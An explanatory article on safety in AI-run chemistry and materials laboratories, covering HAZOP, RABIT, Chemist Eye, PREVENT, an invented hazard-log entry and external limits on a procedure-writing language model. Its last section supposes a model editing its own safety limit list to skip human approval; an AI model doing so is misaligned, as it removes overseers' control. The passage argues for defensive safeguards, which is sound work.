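A-Lab is an automated laboratory that makes inorganic materials. Calculations suggest a compound worth making, and machine-learning models propose the starting powders and the furnace temperature. Robots mix and heat the powders, and a neural network uses X-ray measurements to identify what has formed. If the product is not the intended compound, another algorithm changes the recipe. According to *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery*, A-Lab reported making 41 of 58 target materials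 in a 17-day run.

King rates autonomy from 0, where software only does the calculations people ask for, to 5, where it finds important problems and solves them without human direction. At level 3, the software runs the whole cycle, but only for a question and a range of experiments that people set. By that definition, the first two systems below are at about level 3.

| System | What the software decides | What people decide |
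|---|---|---|
| A-Lab (inorganic materials) | The recipe and how to change it after a failure | The equipment, which limits the materials it can make |
| SAMPLE (protein engineering) | Which proteins to build and test next | The set of possible proteins |
| Coscientist (chemistry) | The plan, and the code that controls the equipment | The goal |

In an ordinary laboratory, the person doing the experiment is also a safeguard, though few hazard logs would list them as one. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for AI-run laboratories, gives the example of a chemist who recognises that a reaction is about to run out of control and steps in. A biologist may spot contamination, and a materials scientist may notice that a machine is about to fail. When software takes over, somebody has to identify each of these checks and replace it with a sensor or a rule.

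Canty, Bennett and colleagues point out in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that a "closed loop" without human intervention often excludes restocking and maintenance. People still come in to refill a bottle or free a jammed arm, and they may not know what the software will do next.

### Why industrial methods fit research poorly

Research laboratories were difficult to analyse even before they used robots. Gasparotto, Grainca and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Safety and Risk Mitigation in Academic Laboratories*, explain that this is because the work changes continually, people often adjust the equipment by hand, and many of the staff are students with limited experience. They cite surveys in which about 27 per cent of researchers had skipped a risk assessment before an experiment, and more than a quarter of laboratory personnel had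 had unreported accidents or injuries. A laboratory that estimates the likelihood of accidents from its own reports will therefore tend to underestimate it.

Even with perfect reporting, a laboratory would have little data on each procedure. Suppose a robot moves 400 vials in a week without dropping one, and the procedure then changes. The staff can be 95 per cent confident only that the old procedure's drop rate was below about 1 in 130. They can combine data from several weeks to get a better figure, but only if a drop is equally likely under each procedure.

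Plüss (2015), working at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, similarly argued in *Enhancement and application of a risk assessment technique* that most established methods require clearly defined processes and resources that universities lack. He reviewed methods designed for research, including guidelines from the American Chemical Society, then developed and tested one called Laboratory Assessment and Risk Analysis (LARA).

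LARA uses a database to match the features of an activity with possible hazards. The assessor rates each hazard on impact, probability, detectability and "worsening factors", which add to one another. A statistical model combines the ratings into a score for ranking the risks. LARA also compares possible safeguards, so a laboratory can decide where to spend its money.

Detectability is particularly relevant to a self-driving laboratory. If a vial breaks at 3 a.m., nobody is there to notice, although the spill is no larger than at noon and the drop may be no more likely. A matrix of severity and likelihood has no separate place to record this difference in detectability.

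Plüss tried LARA with research groups at several Swiss universities and concluded that it suited research of any kind. The trial could show whether researchers can use LARA, but it included far too few groups to show whether the method prevents accidents.

### A HAZOP of a university rig

Gasparotto and colleagues instead adapted HAZOP, the guide-word study that chemical companies use, and carried it out on a university rig for Fischer-Tropsch synthesis. This process turns hydrogen and carbon monoxide, both flammable, into hydrocarbons. The reactor runs at 150 to 350°C and about 20 times atmospheric pressure.

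They first drew up a matrix showing which chemicals, materials and operating conditions were dangerous together. They then divided the rig into four sections and applied the HAZOP guide words to each. They found five high-risk deviations against which the rig had no protection, and initially classed all five as "very severe".

| Section | Deviation | Cause | Reliability required of new safeguards | Planned risk |
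|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Too much flow | Human error | SIL 1 | Noticeable |
| Reactor | Too hot, or reacting too fast | Human error | SIL 1 | Noticeable |
| Reactor | Too little pressure | System failure | SIL 3 | Moderate |
| Reactor | No electric power | System failure | SIL 3 | Moderate |
| Separator | Too much pressure | Human error | SIL 1 | Noticeable |

SIL stands for "safety integrity level". A SIL 1 safeguard may fail up to 1 time in 10 when needed, while a SIL 3 safeguard must fail less than 1 time in 1,000. The rig already had a fume hood and a pressure relief valve, but these were not enough for most deviations, especially those caused by operators' mistakes. Gasparotto and colleagues therefore chose automatic safeguards. An interlock would shut off the furnace if the reactor became too hot, and a backup supply would start in a power cut. The pressure gauges had repeatedly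 failed, so the team also proposed using three gauges and requiring two of them to agree.

These are good reasons to use HAZOP in a laboratory. Before the study, the only protections against someone opening the wrong valve too far were that person's experience and the written procedure. But the risks in the last column are targets, because they assume safeguards the laboratory had not yet installed. SIL 3 is also hard for a university to demonstrate. To show by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that a backup supply fails less than 1 time in 1,000, staff would need about 3,000 successful starts in a row, which would take 58 years at one test a week. In practice they would have to rely on the manufacturer's data for each component.

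Self-driving laboratories are also difficult to assess with HAZOP because the team looks for departures from what the designer intended, while the software is designed to vary the temperature, flow and ingredients. "More temperature" means little until somebody sets an upper limit. The intended reactor temperature on the Fischer-Tropsch rig is already a range, and a self-driving laboratory would need such a range for everything its software can change.

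### RABIT: checking each command

At the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, researchers wrote short programs to control a robot arm and five other devices. Some devices had their own limits, such as a maximum temperature on the hotplate, and some programmers added their own checks. But a device's limits did not cover the equipment around it. The glass door of a powder-dispensing machine had broken more than once because a programmer forgot to open it before sending in the arm.

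*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that checks each command before the equipment receives it. Each type of command has conditions. For example, the arm may enter a device only if the door is open. If a condition is not met, RABIT stops the experiment and alerts the user. Otherwise it lets the command through, then compares the devices' reported states with the expected ones and reports a malfunction if they differ.

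The team drew its rules from three months of recorded commands, the laboratory's existing programs and conversations with its researchers. Eleven rules, such as never closing a door while the arm is inside, should apply to most self-driving laboratories. Four are specific to the Hein Lab, including one that allows a container into the centrifuge only if it has a stopper.

To test RABIT, a colleague played the part of an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to programs. The altered programs ran on a cheap copy of the laboratory, with educational robot arms and mock-ups made of cardboard or toys. RABIT caught eight of the 16 changes at first and 12 after the team modified it. Adding a simulator that checks the arm's path raised the total to 13. RABIT gave no false alarms.

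RABIT's detection rate before the team improved it, eight out of 16, is the best guide to how it would handle unfamiliar mistakes, because the team made the improvements after seeing which errors it had missed. Wattoo and colleagues warn against expecting any of their detection rates in practice.

Two of the missed errors involved vials. In one, the programmer lowered a height setting from 0.10 to 0.08, and the arm smashed a vial against the platform. RABIT did not account for the extra length a held object adds to the arm, which the team later corrected. In the other, the programmer deleted the command to pick up the vial, and the experiment continued without it. The gripper had no pressure sensor, so RABIT could not detect whether the arm was holding anything.

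The team also sorted the 16 errors by severity. This table gives the results before it added the simulator.

| Severity | Example | Errors | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Spilling powder | 3 | 1 |
| Medium-low | Dropping a test tube | 1 | 1 |
| Medium-high | Making a hole in a wall | 6 | 4 |
| High | Breaking an expensive device | 6 | 6 |

RABIT did best on the errors rated most costly, but the rating scale has no category for injury. Broken glassware is rated "medium-low" whether it held water or a toxic solvent. A laboratory that copied these ratings into a hazard log would need to assess the danger to people separately. RABIT also does not account for people near the arm. Staff at a second laboratory in the same university had tried safety sensors but stopped using them because they might malfunction and often gave false alarms.

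Setting up RABIT introduces risks of its own. One researcher spent about three hours describing the equipment to the program, and the team spent another four correcting the description, which had a minus sign where it needed a plus. Stopping an experiment can also be dangerous, for instance if the arm is left holding a volatile substance and somebody bumps into it.

RABIT could still give research laboratories a count of near misses, which they usually lack. Each blocked command has a time, a device and a rule. If the rule about closed doors blocks three commands a month, the laboratory can enter that frequency in its hazard log before another door breaks.

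### Chemist Eye and PREVENT: watching the room

Two systems from the University of Liverpool monitor the laboratory itself. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals mainly with people and fire in a laboratory with three mobile robots. The robots' lithium batteries are flammable, and an ordinary fire alarm does not stop a robot from driving into the flames.

Chemist Eye uses colour and depth cameras to find people. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then judges whether each person is wearing a lab coat or may have collapsed. Infrared cameras monitor chosen places such as a hotplate. For the tests, the team set the threshold for a possible fire at 55°C, which was low enough to reach safely and well above body temperature. When Chemist Eye detects a problem, it warns the staff and asks the model where to send the robots so that they keep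 clear of the danger. Fire has priority over a medical emergency, and both have priority over a missing lab coat.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues reported performance of up to 88 per cent for spotting hazards and 95 per cent for decisions. If both figures applied to the same events and the errors were independent, about 84 per cent of hazards would lead to the right decision. At that rate, the system would be useful as an extra safeguard but not as a replacement for a smoke detector.

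To protect privacy, Chemist Eye does not store camera images in normal operation. A hazard log could keep the time, the temperature and the anonymous map that the system sends to staff. Investigators would then have some evidence of what happened, but no image to check the model's judgement against.

In *PREVENT*, Veeramani, Zhou and colleagues (2025) address hazards that a mobile robot may not detect. They explain that such robots generally operate as if everything is going to plan. A laser scanner can keep a robot from hitting a bench but cannot detect a small vial or a contaminated glove on the floor.

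PREVENT adds cameras and a sensor for chemical vapour. While the robot drives, the system continuously checks the floor up to 0.7 metres ahead and the air within about a metre. Before the arm picks something up, the system inspects the spot. A simple neural network first checks for hazards. If it finds one, a vision-language model identifies the type. The robot can then continue, pause for a second check, or stop until a person tells it to go on.

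In simulated risk scenarios, PREVENT missed no hazards and raised no false alarms. False alarms are a safety problem as well as an inconvenience, because staff may switch off a system that keeps stopping work needlessly. But the team staged these hazards, and a real laboratory will produce spills and broken glass in forms the team did not anticipate.

### Accidents and standards

These papers contain only scattered evidence about accidents. Wattoo and colleagues mention the broken doors in a footnote, without dates or costs, and a researcher who tried RABIT said they had driven the arm into nearby equipment. In 2024 the team wrote that there was no earlier work on the safety and security of self-driving laboratories and no data to compare RABIT against. A published hazard log from even one such laboratory would give others a starting list of hazards and some idea of how often robot arms collide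 with doors.

Certification is also unsettled. Canty and colleagues compare large shared facilities with networks of small laboratories. A large facility may find it easier to obtain certification but needs more certificates, or stricter ones. A small laboratory needs only the certificates for its own work, but may struggle to install the required engineering controls. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of technology and policy, calls for an assessment of the risks before the technology spreads. It distinguishes safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate harm. A log that lists only accidents would omit deliberate misuse, such as using the equipment to make a poison.

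### An illustrative entry: the dropped vial

The following entry and its figures are invented. A mobile robot with a lithium battery moves glass vials of acetone, a flammable solvent, from a rack to its own deck. If it drops one, the vial may break, the vapour may ignite and the fire may reach the battery.

The laboratory makes 20,000 of these transfers a year. Its records suggest that the robot drops 1 vial in 10,000 and that half of the dropped vials break, which makes one spill a year. The staff have no data on fires, so they estimate that 1 spill in 200 would ignite and that 1 fire in 10 would reach the battery while somebody was close enough to be killed.

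20,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 0.0005 a year

The probability of the accident over the laboratory's planned ten-year life is about 0.005. Using the US military's risk matrix, the team rates the accident's severity as catastrophic and its probability as occasional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Flammable solvent in glass vials near a lithium battery |
| Causes | Wrong coordinates; worn gripper; wet or unusually shaped vial |
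| Accident | Vial breaks, vapour ignites, battery catches fire and someone dies |
| Initial risk | 1C, High (0.005 in ten years) |
| Safeguards | Padded tray under the transfer point; pressure sensor in the gripper; vapour sensor |
| Evidence | 60 test drops with vials of water: the tray caught all 60 and none broke |
| Residual risk | 1D, Serious (0.00025 in ten years) |
| Owners | Robotics engineer for the tray and gripper; laboratory manager for the vapour sensor |
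| Acceptance | Head of department, with signature and date |
| Reopen if | The solvent, vial, volume, gripper, battery or transfer point changes; a vial misses the tray; or the robot drops more than two vials in a year |

One line is enough for the three causes because the tray protects against all of them. After 60 successes in 60 tests, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the tray fails less than about 1 time in 20. The team therefore divides the initial probability by 20. It does not lower the probability further for the two sensors, because it has not measured how often they would prevent a fire.

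The weakest figure is the 1 in 200 for ignition. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the residual probability would be 0.0025, which is in the "occasional" category, and the risk would still be High. The head of department should see that range before signing. The team should also record in the log why it did not switch to a nonflammable solvent.

The three monitoring systems would each notice different parts of this accident.

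| System | What it would probably notice |
|---|---|
| RABIT | Some wrong coordinates before the drop; not an empty gripper, unless it has a sensor |
| Chemist Eye | Heat at a place its infrared cameras are watching; not cold solvent on the floor |
| PREVENT | Vapour within about a metre, or broken glass in the robot's path |

Their responses could also conflict. PREVENT stops the robot when it finds a hazard, while Chemist Eye tries to move robots away from a fire. If PREVENT stops the robot beside a pool of acetone and the acetone ignites, PREVENT may keep the robot and its battery there while Chemist Eye tries to move them. The team needs to decide in advance which command has priority and test that case with both systems running.

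### When a language model writes the procedure

Suppose the laboratory now connects a language model to the robot and lets it design experiments overnight. The model proposes running a reaction in diethyl ether, which should work better but boils at about 35°C and ignites far more readily than acetone. It writes a new procedure using the same vials, rack and transfer point. Every command is valid. The door is open, the gripper is empty and the coordinates are correct, so RABIT's published rules would allow the procedure.

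The log entry must be reopened when a new solvent is used, but somebody has to notice the change, as with the pressure vessel's new compressor. In an ordinary laboratory, the student who fetches the ether might ask whether the tray is still adequate. When an AI runs the experiments overnight, people may not learn about the change until morning.

A model can write instructions that the equipment accepts but that are physically dangerous, which *Safe-SDL* describes as a gap between syntax and safety. King similarly points out that a false statement from a language model is undesirable, but a wrong command from one that controls a laboratory can damage equipment or create a safety hazard.

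Researchers have developed tests to check whether models recognise such dangers. *Safe-SDL* reports "significant safety failures" by current models on one of them, LabSafety Bench. *Labference* (2026) mentions another, LABSHIELD, which uses questions with images from several viewpoints to assess whether a model recognises hazards and plans safely. Models change quickly, so a result from early 2026 may already be out of date.

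Even a model with a high score could still miss hazards. If a model recognises 95 per cent of hazards and writes 30 procedures in a night, each with one hazard, it has a 79 per cent chance of missing at least one. The average score may also be misleading for a laboratory whose work differs from the test, as with the note-taker's error rate.

Putting the limits outside the model is safer. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as cars, and argues that the laboratories need safeguards as they take on a wider range of chemistry. *Safe-SDL* borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it defines the conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself. For a laboratory, it would list limits on such things as temperature, pressure, chemical combinations and where a robot arm may move. A procedure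 could run only if it met all of them.

The "reopen if" line of the dropped-vial entry could become part of that list: acetone only, no more than 10 millilitres, this vial and this transfer point. A program separate from the language model would compare each new procedure with the list. The ether procedure would fail the first condition and wait for a person to approve it. The model must not be able to edit the list, or it could remove the condition instead of asking for approval.

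Some limits need checking while the experiment is running. For these, *Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions, which measure how far a system is from its limit and restrict how fast it may approach. If a hotplate must stay below 60°C, the rule might be:

Maximum rise per minute = 0.1 × (60 − current temperature)

At 20°C the plate may warm by 4 degrees a minute, at 50°C by 1 degree, and at 59°C by a tenth of a degree. If the model's command would heat the plate faster, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The guarantee fails if a reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, because no available command will then keep the plate below the limit.

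*Safe-SDL* also proposes treating each operation like a bank transfer, which either goes through completely or not at all. The software requests the operation, reserves the equipment, simulates the result and checks it against the limits. The equipment acts only after these steps, and sensors then confirm what happened. If a step fails, the system aborts the operation and records why. Software can cancel a reservation but can't undo a physical event such as an ether spill, so safety depends mostly on the checks made before the equipment acts.

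Software could use these records to update the hazard log automatically. When a procedure is blocked, the software could reopen the relevant entry, attach the simulation and notify the entry's owner. A person should still decide whether to change the limit, because a model that is trying to run the experiment is poorly suited to judge whether the limit is too strict.

The limits also keep reviewing manageable. If each of the 30 overnight procedures takes 20 minutes to read, a reviewer needs ten hours and will probably start skimming. If 27 are within limits that people have already assessed, the reviewer only has to read the other three, which takes an hour. The ether procedure would be one of those three. The robot would leave its vials in the rack until the team had repeated the drop tests, revised the ignition estimate and obtained a new signature.
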